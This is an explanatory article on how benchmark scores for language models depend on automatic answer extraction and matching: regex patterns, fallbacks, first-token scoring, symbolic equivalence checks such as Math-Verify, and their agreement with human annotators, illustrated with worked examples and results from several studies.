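# How far automatic answer matching and reasoning-trace checking can be trusted in evaluating language models

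## From a model's text to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which researchers use to compare language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The published score is usually the percentage of questions the model answered correctly. Because a benchmark may hold thousands of questions and researchers may run dozens of models on it, a program usually does the marking. It searches each model's text for a final answer and compares it with the known answer. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government bodies that test AI, defines automated evaluation as scoring "without direct human judgement of correctness for individual test items".

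Models mostly write out some working before they answer, because they do better that way, but this makes their replies harder to mark than a bare letter or number. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Average accuracy was 43.1 percent when the prompt allowed only the final answer and 73.6 percent when the models could reason first. The scoring program therefore has to pick an answer out of a paragraph, or out of many pages. A reader of the score can doubt whether the program found and judged the answer properly, and whether a right final answer is any evidence of the quality of the reasoning before it.

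### Two questions and their outputs

Take a multiple-choice question from MMLU-Redux, a hand-corrected selection from the widely used test MMLU. It asks on which continent people have found most of the Venus figurines, which are small prehistoric statuettes of women. The options are A. Europe, B. Africa, C. Asia and D. Australia. A typical reply (invented here) might run:

> Venus figurines date from the Upper Palaeolithic. Excavators have found them from France to Siberia, so Europe and Asia are both possible, but most of the known sites lie in Europe. Answer: A

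The arithmetic question, also invented, is how much a school still owes after ordering 50 calculators at $24.50 each and paying partly with a $25 voucher.

> The calculators cost 50 × $24.50 = $1,225. The voucher takes off $25, which leaves $1,225 − $25. Final answer: $1,200.00

Everything the model returns for one question is its *output*. The steps it writes to reach an answer are the *reasoning trace*, which some models put in a separate channel and others put in the same message as the answer. The *final answers* in these examples are "A" and "$1,200.00". The benchmark's files contain a *reference answer* for each question, in this case "A" and "1200".

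The *extractor* is the program that finds the final answer in a model's output. In the first output, it looks for the word "Answer:" and takes the letter after it. In the second, it takes whatever follows "Final answer:". Even in texts this short, a poor rule can extract the wrong answer. For example, an extractor that took the first number in the calculator output would return 50.

The *matcher* then decides whether the extracted answer equals the reference. It can compare the letter as it is, but "$1,200.00" and "1200" are different strings, so it first normalises the sum of money by removing the dollar sign and the comma and reading the rest as a number. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues give "2.00" and "2$" as an example of the same problem. The letter and the sum both match their references, so the program records a 1 for each question. It records a 0 for a mismatch. The extractor and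 matcher together make up the *grader*. A single language model can also do both jobs, in which case it is called a *judge*.

The last step is an average. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, write the procedure as a formula. For question i, the model f produces an output tᵢ, the extraction method s turns it into an answer ĉᵢ = s(tᵢ), and aᵢ is the reference. Over N questions,

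Acc(f, s) = (1/N) × Σ 1[ĉᵢ = aᵢ]

where the bracketed term is 1 if the two answers are equal and 0 if they are not. Accuracy here depends on s as well as on f. Run a different extractor over the very same outputs and the model may get a different score.

### When the program finds no answer

The formula doesn't specify what to record when the extractor finds no answer, and papers handle this case differently. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) scored such outputs as wrong. They made up only 1.5 percent of its 345,600 multiple-choice responses, so the choice mattered little. *ABCD* (2026) picked an answer at random.

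Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, took a more elaborate route for their test of what models know about English and Kiswahili as school languages. Six text patterns search each multiple-choice output for a letter. If none fits, a judge reads the output. If the judge can't settle it either, the question drops out of the average, and the researchers report how many dropped out. (Short written answers go straight to three judges from three companies, who see the output without its reasoning trace and decide by majority.)

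A rough calculation from their figures shows how much the convention can change the score for the same outputs. In English, the patterns found no answer in 34 of the 137 outputs from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the other 103, 95 were right. Dropping the 34 outputs gives a score of 92.2 percent, and counting them as wrong gives 69.3 percent. Replacing each missing answer with a random guess among four options would give about 75.5 percent on average. When the judge read the 34 outputs, all of them were right, for a score of 94.2 percent.

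Dropping unread outputs amounts to assuming that they are right about as often as the rest. That was close enough for Sonnet, but it overstated the accuracy of the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which was 53.6 percent without the unread outputs and 48.9 percent once the judge had read them.

### Four outcomes of a verdict

When the grader finds an answer, its verdict is correct if it accepts a correct answer or rejects a wrong one. It can also make two kinds of error. Rejecting a correct answer is a *false rejection* (many papers write "false negative"), and accepting a wrong or invalid answer is a *false acceptance* ("false positive").

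The table below sorts 100 invented verdicts this way.

| | Answer truly correct | Answer truly wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 63 | 3 | 66 |
| Grader rejects | 7 | 27 | 34 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

*Precision* is the share of accepted answers that are truly correct:

precision = correct accepted / all accepted = 63 / 66 ≈ 0.95

*Recall* is the share of truly correct answers that the grader accepts:

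recall = correct accepted / all correct = 63 / 70 = 0.90

*Specificity* is the share of truly wrong answers that the grader rejects:

specificity = wrong rejected / all wrong = 27 / 30 = 0.90

The grader agrees with the truth on 63 + 27 = 90 verdicts out of 100. That sounds good, but a grader that accepted every output without looking would agree on 70, simply because 70 of the answers are correct. *Cohen's kappa* takes out the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

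kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.90, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the grader assigned its 66 acceptances and 34 rejections at random. It would accept a correct answer with probability 0.66 × 0.70 and reject a wrong one with probability 0.34 × 0.30, which add up to 0.564. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.564) / (1 − 0.564), or about 0.77. The grader that accepts everything has a kappa of 0. Some papers multiply kappa by 100, so 0.77 appears as 77.

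Some of these measures change with the share of correct answers, even if the grader's recall and specificity do not. Suppose the same grader, with both still at 0.90, marks a stronger model that gets 90 of 100 answers right. It accepts 81 correct answers and one wrong one. Precision rises to 0.99 and raw agreement stays at 0.90, but kappa falls to 0.59 because more agreement is now expected by chance. Kappas from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the shares of correct answers are similar. Lelièvre and colleagues report kappa next to raw agreement for this reason. Their three judges agreed pairwise on 92.8 to 96.4 percent of the short English answers, with kappas between 0.773 and 0.897. However, those figures only compare the judges with one another, and all three can make the same mistake.

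The invented grader reports a score of 66 percent when the true score is 70. Its seven false rejections lower the score and its three false acceptances partly offset them, so a score can look nearly right even when the grader makes errors in both directions.

### Three questions inside one verdict

Sorting verdicts into four categories requires a shared definition of a "correct" output. People may define it differently, because a single score of 1 or 0 can stand for the answers to three separate questions.

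A grader may not record the answer the model meant. Molfese and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the capital of France, where option A is Berlin and option C is Paris. The model replies that the capital is "A. Paris". An extractor that looks for letters returns A, and the matcher marks it wrong. A person reading the reply could decide that the model meant Paris or, more strictly, that it failed to give a usable answer. Molfese and colleagues told their human annotators to apply the stricter reading.

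The grader can only check an answer against the reference, and references have gaps. While building their benchmark, Lelièvre and colleagues noticed that many models repeatedly gave the same "wrong" short answer, which was a valid synonym missing from the list of accepted answers. A correct answer can therefore get a 0 even when the extractor and matcher work as designed.

*Does the reasoning support the answer?* One of the small models that Molfese and colleagues tested on the figurine question wrote that the majority of Venus figurines come from Europe, but ended with "Answer: B. Africa". A grader that reads only the last line marks this response wrong, even though the reasoning reached the right continent. The same grader would mark a response correct if it argued for Africa but ended with "Answer: A", and this does more harm to the score's meaning.

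Reasoning can also be bad even when it leads to the stated answer. Suppose the calculator output had put 50 × $24.50 at $1,175 and then *added* the $25 voucher. The total is again $1,200, because the two mistakes cancel out. This trace is *consistent*, because the written steps lead to the final answer, but the reasoning is unsound. *Faithfulness*, which is whether the written steps reflect what produced the answer inside the model, is a separate and harder question.

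### What makes a grader valid

In psychological testing, a test has construct validity if it measures what its designers intend it to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies this idea to language model benchmarks. By the same standard, a grader's verdicts are valid if they measure what the score is presented as measuring.

Whether a score is valid therefore depends on the claim it is used to support. Say a model solves the calculator problem but writes "the school owes twelve hundred dollars" where the prompt asked for "Final answer:" and a number. Rejecting the answer would be fair in a test of following instructions, but in a test of arithmetic it would be a false rejection, because the score would mix two abilities. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues object to pattern-based grading for much the same reason. Similarly, a grader that ignores the reasoning trace can be valid for the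 claim "this model ends on the right answer 80 percent of the time". It gives much weaker support for the claim that the model can reason its way through 80 percent of the problems, which is how readers often interpret a benchmark score. NAAIMES warns of a related problem, in which the decision to automate leads evaluators to favour whatever a machine can score easily.

### People as the standard, and their mistakes

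Researchers usually check whether a grader is valid by having people read a sample of outputs and comparing their verdicts with the grader's. NAAIMES recommends this for any automated scoring, on a representative sample. Human readers are a useful check because identifying the answer in a text depends on understanding ordinary language, and a competent reader can handle phrasings that no programmer foresaw. Readers also tend to agree with each other. When the four annotators in the study by Molfese and colleagues read the same 200 outputs, their average pairwise kappa was 0.985.

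But "human judgement" refers to different tasks in different studies. Those four annotators did not see the reference answer. They recorded which option the model meant, or marked the output as having no valid answer if the reasoning contradicted the conclusion. For *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on a multilingual European model, the annotator saw the reference and marked whether the model's answer matched it. The output that argues for Africa and ends with "Answer: A" has no valid answer under the instructions of Molfese and colleagues, but probably counts as a match under the EuroLLM instructions. A grader could therefore agree almost perfectly with one of these standards and still fail the other on outputs whose reasoning contradicts their final answer.

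People also make reading errors. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had 11 people check a judge's verdicts and collected 3,212 human labels, of which 80 differed from the judge's. A third of those 80 were ambiguous answers that a reasonable person could have marked either way. Human reading errors accounted for 19 percent and the judge's reading errors for 17 percent, so in these cases people misread about as often as the judge did. Counting disagreements misses outputs that both got wrong. Careful reading also doesn't fix a faulty reference, because an annotator asked only whether two answers match will reject the missing synonym just as the program did.

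## Finding the final answer with text patterns

Most extractors are short lists of text patterns. Programmers write the patterns as *regular expressions*, or regexes, a notation in which some characters stand for themselves and others stand for a kind of character. In `Answer: [A-Z]`, the text `Answer: ` stands for itself and `[A-Z]` stands for any one capital letter. This regex matches "Answer: A" anywhere in an output, and the program keeps the letter.

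A regex matches only text that fits its pattern. The one above misses "answer: A" because of the lowercase a in "answer", `Answer: **A**` because of the asterisks chatbots use for bold type, and "I'd go with Europe" because it doesn't follow the format at all. Researchers therefore write several patterns and try them in order.

### A list of 18 patterns

Molfese and colleagues read a sample of outputs and wrote 18 patterns tuned to the most common ways of answering. Four match "Answer:" and a letter, which may be in round or square brackets. Two match outputs that begin with the letter, as in "A." or "(A)." Six match "correct answer is" and a letter, with or without brackets and line breaks. The last six match only the word "is" and a letter.

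The program tries the patterns in that order on the whole output and stops at the first one that matches. If that pattern matches in several places, the program takes the earliest match. The table applies the list to five invented replies to the question about the Venus figurines, where A is Europe and B is Africa. The third column shows the result if the program took the last match instead.

| Output | First match | Last match | What the model meant |
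|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the known sites lie in Europe. Answer: A | A | A | A |
| The correct answer is B. No, Africa has the oldest human fossils. For figurines, the correct answer is A. | B | A | A |
| The correct answer is A. Many students think the correct answer is B. | A | B | A |
| A common guess is B. But most sites are in Europe, so I choose A. | B | B | A |
| Most sites are in Europe, so it may be A. | none | none | A |

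In the second reply, the model corrects itself, and the pattern list returns the wrong letter. Taking the last match fixes that case but breaks the third, where the model adds a remark after answering. Neither rule helps with the fourth, because "is B." is the only phrase in it that matches any of the 18 patterns.

A real output from the study shows the opposite error. A small model had to say which of four statements about a cubic function was true. It discussed them one at a time and ended each paragraph the same way, saying that the correct answer is A, then B, and so on to D. The first match is A, the true statement, so the program would give the model a point. It would give no point if it used the last match, D. The human annotators labelled the output as having no valid answer.

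### Patterns for numbers

Answers to arithmetic questions don't come from a short list of letters, so many extractors take the last number in the output, on the assumption that a model finishes with its answer. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) used this rule to test whether models had memorised the GSM8K benchmark, comparing it with 1,205 newly commissioned problems called GSM1k. The evaluation ran on a version of the LM Evaluation Harness, free software that many laboratories use to run benchmarks.

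The researchers noticed that the extractor marked some correct answers wrong because the model had not followed the format of the examples in the prompt. For some models, they had people extract the badly formatted answers by hand. The paper's main conclusions hardly changed, probably because they depended on the difference between a model's scores on the two sets of problems, and the same extractor had marked both.

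A score on a single set of problems has no such protection, and it can depend heavily on the rule. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment on Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The experimenters ran it once on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions, froze the outputs and scored them with three extractors:

- The last number in the text gave an accuracy of 90.37 percent.
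- The number after "####", the marker that GSM8K's own solutions use, gave 87.87 percent.
- A loose rule that searched for certain phrases or an equals sign gave 54.59 percent.

The third rule probably went wrong when responses included intermediate steps. In the calculator problem from the previous section, the first equals sign comes before $1,225, the price without the voucher. A rule that stopped there would return that intermediate result.

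Even the examples in software manuals need care. *Custom Metrics & Filters*, a guide to lm-evaluation-harness, describes extraction as a chain of small steps called filters. Its sample filter for numbers keeps the first unbroken run of digits, which fails on the calculator output. Even on a bare "$1,200.00" it would return 1, because the comma ends the run. If there are no digits, it returns an empty string, which the sample matcher scores as 0. The sample task stops the model at the first line break, so the filter suits replies that are just a plain whole number, but it would give meaningless results if copied into a test with visible reasoning.

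For harder mathematics, the usual marker is `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame around the answer. The evaluation software in NVIDIA's *Math (natural language)* extracts the contents of the last box by default, but users can supply their own pattern instead. If the model boxes its answer, the answer is much harder to confuse with a step in the working than a bare number would be.

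### Fallbacks

A *fallback* is a looser rule that the program tries only when stricter ones find nothing. *PetriBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about systems that change state, looks for "Final Answer:" followed by a whole number or by True or False. If the marker is missing, it takes the last standalone value of the right type. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) tries four rules in order for GSM8K: a number after "####", a number in a box, a number after "the answer is", and the last standalone number.

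Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives one of the longest lists of patterns in current use. The company independently tests new models and publishes rankings. Its multiple-choice prompt asks for a last line such as "Answer: A", and its main pattern looks for that line, ignoring case and allowing for some bold or italic markup. Eight fallback patterns follow, starting with a boxed letter and the phrase "answer is B" and ending with any capital letter before a space or punctuation mark. The program always takes the last match, to allow for models that correct themselves.

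Each additional fallback leaves fewer outputs without an extracted answer, but makes the program more likely to extract something else. Suppose a model skips the requested last line and writes "The answer is clearly Europe, option A." The second fallback, as Artificial Analysis prints it, accepts any letter after "answer is", so it captures the "c" in "clearly". *ABCD* describes a similar problem in the evaluation code for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options from A to J. As a last resort, that code takes the final standalone letter in that range, so it can mistake the pronoun "I" for the ninth option. *ABCD* replaced this step with one that captures the answer's full wording.

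*New Evidence, Same Choice* (2026) reports errors of this kind from a test in which models that read images choose physical experiments. The prompt asked for a last line with an option letter. One model ended its reasoning with "ANSWER: STOP", which was a valid action but not a letter. The extractor looked for standalone letters before action names, so it found a D earlier in the reasoning and recorded a decision to measure mass. In another part of the test, the software stopped the model as soon as it wrote "ANSWER:", before it could give a number, so the extractor could take a number from the explanation instead.

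A low share of unreadable outputs is weak evidence that extraction works. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* reports that its four rules for extracting GSM8K answers left less than 0.1 percent of outputs without an answer. But the last rule accepts any standalone number, so it would find an answer in almost any attempt at an arithmetic problem, even if it picked the wrong number.

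Some researchers use a language model only when text patterns find no answer. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) uses patterns to search for a box or "Answer:" and sends outputs with neither to a small OpenAI model. This keeps costs low because most outputs never go to the small model, but it also means that the model doesn't check outputs from which the patterns extracted the wrong answer. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reverses the order, using a model to extract the letter first and patterns only when the model returns nothing. Only 71 of 102,048 outputs remained without a usable answer, and the researchers excluded them from the scores.

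### How often patterns find nothing

The *miss rate* is the share of outputs in which no pattern finds an answer. Published miss rates range from zero to nearly 100 percent, even within one study. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues applied the same patterns to all their models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the patterns found no answer in 0.1 percent of outputs from EuroLLM-22B, which has 22 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training), and in 97.6 percent of outputs from EuroLLM-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion. A larger model can also have a higher miss rate than a smaller one. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the miss rate was 4.9 percent for the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus and 21.2 percent for the 70-billion-parameter version.

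*ABCD* found that about 98 percent of outputs fitted its main patterns for most of the models it tested on MMLU-Pro, but only 70 to 80 percent did for two DeepSeek models. Comparing those two with the rest would therefore partly measure differences in how the models write their answers.

The prompt and the length limit also affect how often an extractor finds an answer. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) studied whether models cost less to run when told to write tersely. Before comparing scores, they checked how often their extractor found an answer. In the ordinary condition, models could write at most 400 tokens (a *token* is a word or a piece of one). On the science and mathematics questions of MMLU, the extractor found an answer in 85 percent of outputs from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 49 percent of those from Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model. They counted the rest as wrong.

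Gemma's accuracy then seemed to double, from 36.5 to 71.9 percent, when the prompt asked for a telegraphic style. But the extractor now found an answer in 88 percent of its outputs. Dividing accuracy by the extraction rate gives a rough estimate that, among outputs with an extracted answer, about 74 percent were right before the change and 82 percent after it. Most of the apparent gain came from easier extraction. Adeyemi and colleagues decided not to report such gains unless the extractor had found an answer in at least 95 percent of the ordinary outputs. Of their 80 combinations of model, benchmark and condition, 45 fell short. The lowest extraction rate was 3.7 percent, for Sonnet 4.6 on a test of common sense with a prompt that asked for no particular format.

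Models that reason at length can also run out of tokens before they answer, because the reasoning counts towards the same limit. In *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), a study of whether models keep to ecologically sound choices under pressure, tight limits left about 95 percent of the responses of two reasoning models without a readable choice. A better pattern can't help with such outputs because, in the paper's words, "no parser can recover an answer that was never generated". It may also do harm, since a rule that takes the last number will return whatever the model was calculating when the limit cut it off. Zhang and colleagues met a mild form of the problem in 2024 and raised the harness's limit from 256 tokens to 1,000 so that models could finish. Artificial Analysis now allows reasoning models the maximum length that their makers permit.

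More capable models still break the required answer format. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) gave models problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for school students. Its scoring program compares answers with the references line by line, so one missing line can cause all the answers after it to be marked wrong. The organisers repaired superficial faults, such as item labels that a model had copied into its answers. The repairs never lowered a score, and they raised Claude Opus's from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0.

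But an extractor is sometimes right to return nothing, because some outputs contain no valid answer. Molfese and colleagues had people read 250 outputs in which models had reasoned before answering, and the readers found no valid answer in 29 of them. The model had contradicted itself in 11 of these, reached the length limit in 10, given an irrelevant response in seven, and refused to answer in one.

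### Reading the first token instead

There is a way to score multiple-choice questions without searching any text. A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The evaluator ends the prompt with "Answer:", reads the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token, and records the largest. In the notation of Molfese and colleagues,

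ĉ = argmax P(c | q, C, "Answer:")

where q is the question, C is the set of options, and c runs over their letters. This takes a single step of computation and always produces a letter.

Because this method always produces a letter, it can record an answer the model would not have given. Suppose the probabilities of the next token are 0.70 for "The", 0.12 for "A", 0.08 for "B", 0.06 for "C" and 0.01 for "D". The program records A, the most probable of the four letters, although the model was about to begin a sentence and might have ended it with C. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) calls this *misalignment* and distinguishes it from *misinterpretation*, in which the first token is "A", but only as the first word of a sentence such as "A desert is dry".

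First-token scoring doesn't work when the answer follows reasoning. If the model needs three lines of arithmetic to get from 50 calculators to $1,200, its probabilities before the first line don't reflect the result of the third. *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision–Language Models* (2026) tested first-token scoring on a model that handles images and text. Accuracy was 80.26 percent when the prompt asked for the answer directly and 45.78 percent when it asked for reasoning first. With the reasoning prompt, first-token scoring picked the first option about 94 percent of the time.

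The researchers then let the model write out its reasoning and extracted the choice at the end. Accuracy over the 4,241 questions rose back to 75.24 percent, with 215 unreadable outputs counted as wrong. Excluding those outputs, it would be about 79 percent. Reading the probabilities too early therefore caused almost all of the drop from 80 to 46 percent.

Reading the output early can also record the answer to a different question. In *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026), the prompt quotes a multiple-choice question and then asks for a forecast as one of five numbers. The most likely next token was "A". When allowed to continue freely, the model answered the quoted question first and only then gave the forecast. A program that compared only the probabilities of the five numbers would still have reported one of them as the model's forecast. The paper therefore also checks the total probability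 of the permitted options.

### How well patterns agree with people

Molfese and colleagues compared patterns and first-token scoring with human annotators under four styles of prompt. One gave only the question and the options. Another asked the model to reason and then finish with "Answer:" and a letter. A third asked for only that line, and the last included five solved examples. The researchers ran eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on the 5,700 questions of MMLU-Redux and sampled 250 outputs from each style, 1,000 in all. Each of the four annotators read 400 of them, 200 shared by all four and 200 of their own. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance. The first two rows compare the methods with the annotators, and the last compares the annotators with one another.

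| | Question only | Reasoning first | Fixed format | Solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 0.907 | 0.843 | 0.979 | 0.973 |
| First token | 0.747 | – | 0.941 | 0.904 |
| Human readers | 0.982 | 0.970 | 0.987 | 1.000 |

When the prompt fixes the answer format, the patterns agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other. When the models reason first, agreement between the patterns and people falls from 0.979 to 0.843, while agreement among people falls only from 0.987 to 0.970. The reasoning prompt also includes an instruction to end with a line of the form "Answer: A", which the first of the 18 patterns matches, but small models often don't follow it. xFinder, a language model trained to extract answers, agrees more closely with the human readers than the patterns do, at about 0.90.

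First-token scoring did worse than text patterns in every style where the researchers could use both, and much worse without a fixed format. For models that answer in sentences, the only reason to use it seems to be that it takes little compute.

### Forcing a format or letting the model reason

An evaluator could avoid most of these problems by requiring models to answer with only a letter, but the models then lose the benefit of reasoning. Molfese and colleagues found that the choice of extractor can hide this loss. When they scored outputs with text patterns, their eight models averaged 57.7 percent on MMLU-Redux with the fixed format and 57.6 percent with reasoning, so reasoning appeared to give no benefit. When they scored the same outputs with xFinder, the averages were 58.0 and 60.3 percent. The patterns had found no answer in 8.2 percent of the reasoned outputs but only 0.6 percent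 of the formatted ones, which was enough to hide the gain.

The effect was largest in science and mathematics, where the miss rate with reasoning reached 11.3 percent and the gain from reasoning, as measured with xFinder, was 3.6 points. In the humanities, xFinder showed no gain over the fixed format. The averages also hide large differences between models. On the reasoned outputs, scores from patterns and xFinder differed by 0.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B but by six points for Llama-2-7B. With patterns, reasoning appeared to lower Llama-2-7B's score by more than five points, while xFinder showed almost no change.

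Solved examples gave the best average, 60.7 percent, with a miss rate of 0.8 percent. They may resolve the dilemma only for models like these, however. A model of 1 to 8 billion parameters with a limit of 512 tokens gains little from reasoning, so it loses little when an example teaches it to answer briefly. The researchers left out larger models because of cost and expected them to behave the same way. The later miss rates suggest that larger models follow formats better on average, with striking exceptions. Larger models also have more to gain from long reasoning, so a rule that prevents it would presumably lower their scores more.

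People who are judged only by the score sometimes stop asking models to write out their reasoning. In the IOL-AI Challenge, 33 teams tried having their models do this, and on average it lowered their scores, because it made answers harder to extract and used up the time allowed. None of the six best teams kept it. The top three asked for answers only and put their effort into extracting them. Their results don't show that reasoning is unhelpful for linguistic puzzles.

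A method that uses fewer resources is to separate the reasoning from the final answer. *Beyond the greenwash* lets the model finish reasoning, then makes a second request in which the model can return only one of the permitted options. This gave a usable answer for 96 to 100 percent of the items on every affected model. For CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, Artificial Analysis used two requests until October 2026, one for the solution and one to put the answer into the required form. In the current version, the model submits its derivation and its answer in separate fields, so no program has to find the answer in the prose.

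Artificial Analysis has largely stopped using text patterns to find the answer letter. As of November 2026, none of the nine tests in its main index uses them this way. It still does so in tests it reports separately, including GPQA Diamond (a selection of 198 GPQA questions), which it dropped from the index in September.

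## Deciding by rule whether two answers are the same

Numbers, formulas and phrases are harder to match than multiple-choice letters because the same answer can take many forms. Some matchers accept only identical text, while others use algebra to compare answers. More lenient rules accept correct answers that a strict rule would reject, but they also accept some wrong ones.

### Strings and numbers

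The strictest rule is *exact match*, which accepts an answer only if it has the same characters as the reference. It rejects "24.0" if the reference is "24", so most matchers clean both strings first. The matcher in *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils*, from Alibaba's model-sharing platform ModelScope, is a simplified version of the official evaluation code for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math models. It deletes dollar signs, spaces and final full stops, turns number words into digits, and drops decimal parts that contain only zeros. "24.0" becomes "24", and the calculator answer "$1,200.00" becomes "1,200".

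It also deletes units. Its list of units includes hours, minutes and centimetres, along with words from a collection of arithmetic problems, such as "monkey", "soldier" and "toy". With the units gone, "12 cm" matches "12", but "3 hours" also matches "3 minutes". The list also contains single letters, so the cleaning reduces both "a+c" and "c+d" to a plus sign.

If both cleaned strings are numbers, the matcher compares their values. It ignores commas and allows a small relative error, because models round. For an answer a and a reference r, the rule is

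|a − r| ≤ 0.0001 × max(|a|, |r|)

This tolerance allows an error of 12 cents on the school's bill of $1,200 and an error of 100 on a reference of 1,000,000. The matcher also compares the answer with the reference multiplied or divided by 100, so that "50%" can match 0.5. It would therefore also accept $12 or $120,000 for the school's bill.

### Subtracting one answer from the other

String cleaning can't show that √8 and 2√2 are the same number. A *symbolic* matcher can, because it treats the two answers as expressions and does algebra on them. Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* is a widely used example from the company that hosts many openly available models. It works in four steps:

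1. Text patterns find the answer in the output, and a cleaning step repairs small faults in it.
2. A parser works out which operation applies to which part and builds an expression in SymPy, a free algebra program. The typed text `2\sqrt{2}` becomes the product of 2 and the square root of 2.
3. The program compares the two strings and then the structure of the two expressions, which is enough to match a + b with b + a.
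4. If they still differ, it compares their numerical values to a set precision. It also subtracts one expression from the other, simplifies the result and tests whether it is zero.

For the two square roots, the subtraction gives

√8 − 2√2 = √4 × √2 − 2√2 = 2√2 − 2√2 = 0

The table shows what these steps do to five pairs of answers. The cleaning rules are from ModelScope's matcher, which also ends with a subtraction in SymPy.

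| Pair | After cleaning | Deciding test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.0 and 24 | 24 and 24 | the strings are identical | accept |
| ½ and 0.5 | ½ and 0.5 | ½ − 0.5 = 0 | accept |
| √8 and 2√2 | √8 and 2√2 | 2√2 − 2√2 = 0 | accept |
| 90° and 0.5π | 90 and 0.5π | 90 − 0.5π ≈ 88.43 | reject |
| 3 hours and 180 minutes | 3 and 180 | 3 and 180 are different numbers | reject |

The last two pairs fail in the final comparison because the cleaning step removed the degree sign and the units. A matcher that kept them could multiply 90 by π/180 and 3 by 60 and find both pairs equal. Hugging Face also strips units, turning "10 cm" into "10". Converting units would help only when the answer includes them. If a model writes "45" without a unit and the reference is π/4, a reader needs to see the question to know that the model was working in degrees.

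Richardson's theorem shows that no program can decide for every pair of mathematical expressions whether they are equal. Benchmark answers are usually too simple for this to matter, but some simplifications take a very long time, so Math-Verify stops long computations.

Mathematical equality can also be the wrong test. Suppose a question asks for the factors of x² − 2x + 1, and the model just copies the expression back. A matcher that only checks whether the difference between the answer and the reference, (x − 1)², is zero would mark this correct. Math-Verify guards against one version of this problem. It rejects the inequality 1 < x < 2 when the reference is the interval (1, 2), because a model asked to solve an inequality could otherwise get credit for repeating it. It does accept the interval when the inequality is the reference, so passing the two answers to the program in the wrong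 order can change the verdict.

Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the company replaced the grader on its public ranking of open models. The test consisted of 1,324 hard problems from MATH, a collection of school competition problems. The old grader could fail when extracting, parsing or comparing answers. It extracted nothing from "So it's 1/9" because the answer wasn't given in the required sentence, it couldn't parse matrices or intervals, and it treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different. After the company re-scored all 3,751 models, the average score rose by 4.66 points, or 61 problems. This increase doesn't by itself show that the new grader is more accurate, because a grader that accepted more wrong answers would also raise scores. Measuring accuracy requires comparing the grader's verdicts with answers already labeled correct or incorrect.

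### How many correct answers the rules reject

Huang, Zeng and colleagues made that comparison in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025). They drew 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics collections that laboratories use to train models, and gathered 2,000 outputs per collection. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each answer as equivalent to the reference or not. People checked 1,000 of the labels and agreed closely with GPT-4o (kappa 0.93).

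The researchers then ran three rule-based matchers on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model that reasons at length. The table shows recall, the share of correct answers that each matcher accepted. The last column is a simple average of the other four.

| Matcher | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
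| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The paper's headline figure, an average recall of 86 percent, is for the VERL matcher, the weakest of the three. The other two missed about half as many correct answers. All three did worst on Skywork-OR1, the hardest set.

Precision was about 0.99 or higher everywhere, so an accepted answer was almost certainly correct. The share of wrong answers that a matcher accepts can still be higher than 1 percent. If 80 of 100 answers are correct and a matcher has a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.99, it accepts 72 correct answers and about 0.7 wrong ones, which is about 4 percent of the 20 wrong answers. This rate is still low, and the main fault of these matchers is clearly that they reject correct answers.

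Some of the rejected answers could be matched to the reference just by applying a definition. In one question, the model had to count the points where the diagonals of an n-sided polygon cross, if no three meet at the same point. The reference was the binomial coefficient C(n, 4), the number of ways to choose four corners. The model wrote n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24, which is the same quantity expanded. Another false rejection was the angle 45° where the reference was π/4.

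Recall was also lower for stronger models. Math-Verify's average recall was 0.92 on the outputs of two DeepSeek models that reason at length, and higher on the outputs of weaker models. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that only the strong models solve the hardest problems, which tend to have complicated answers that the rules can't match. A rule-based matcher may therefore understate a stronger model's lead.

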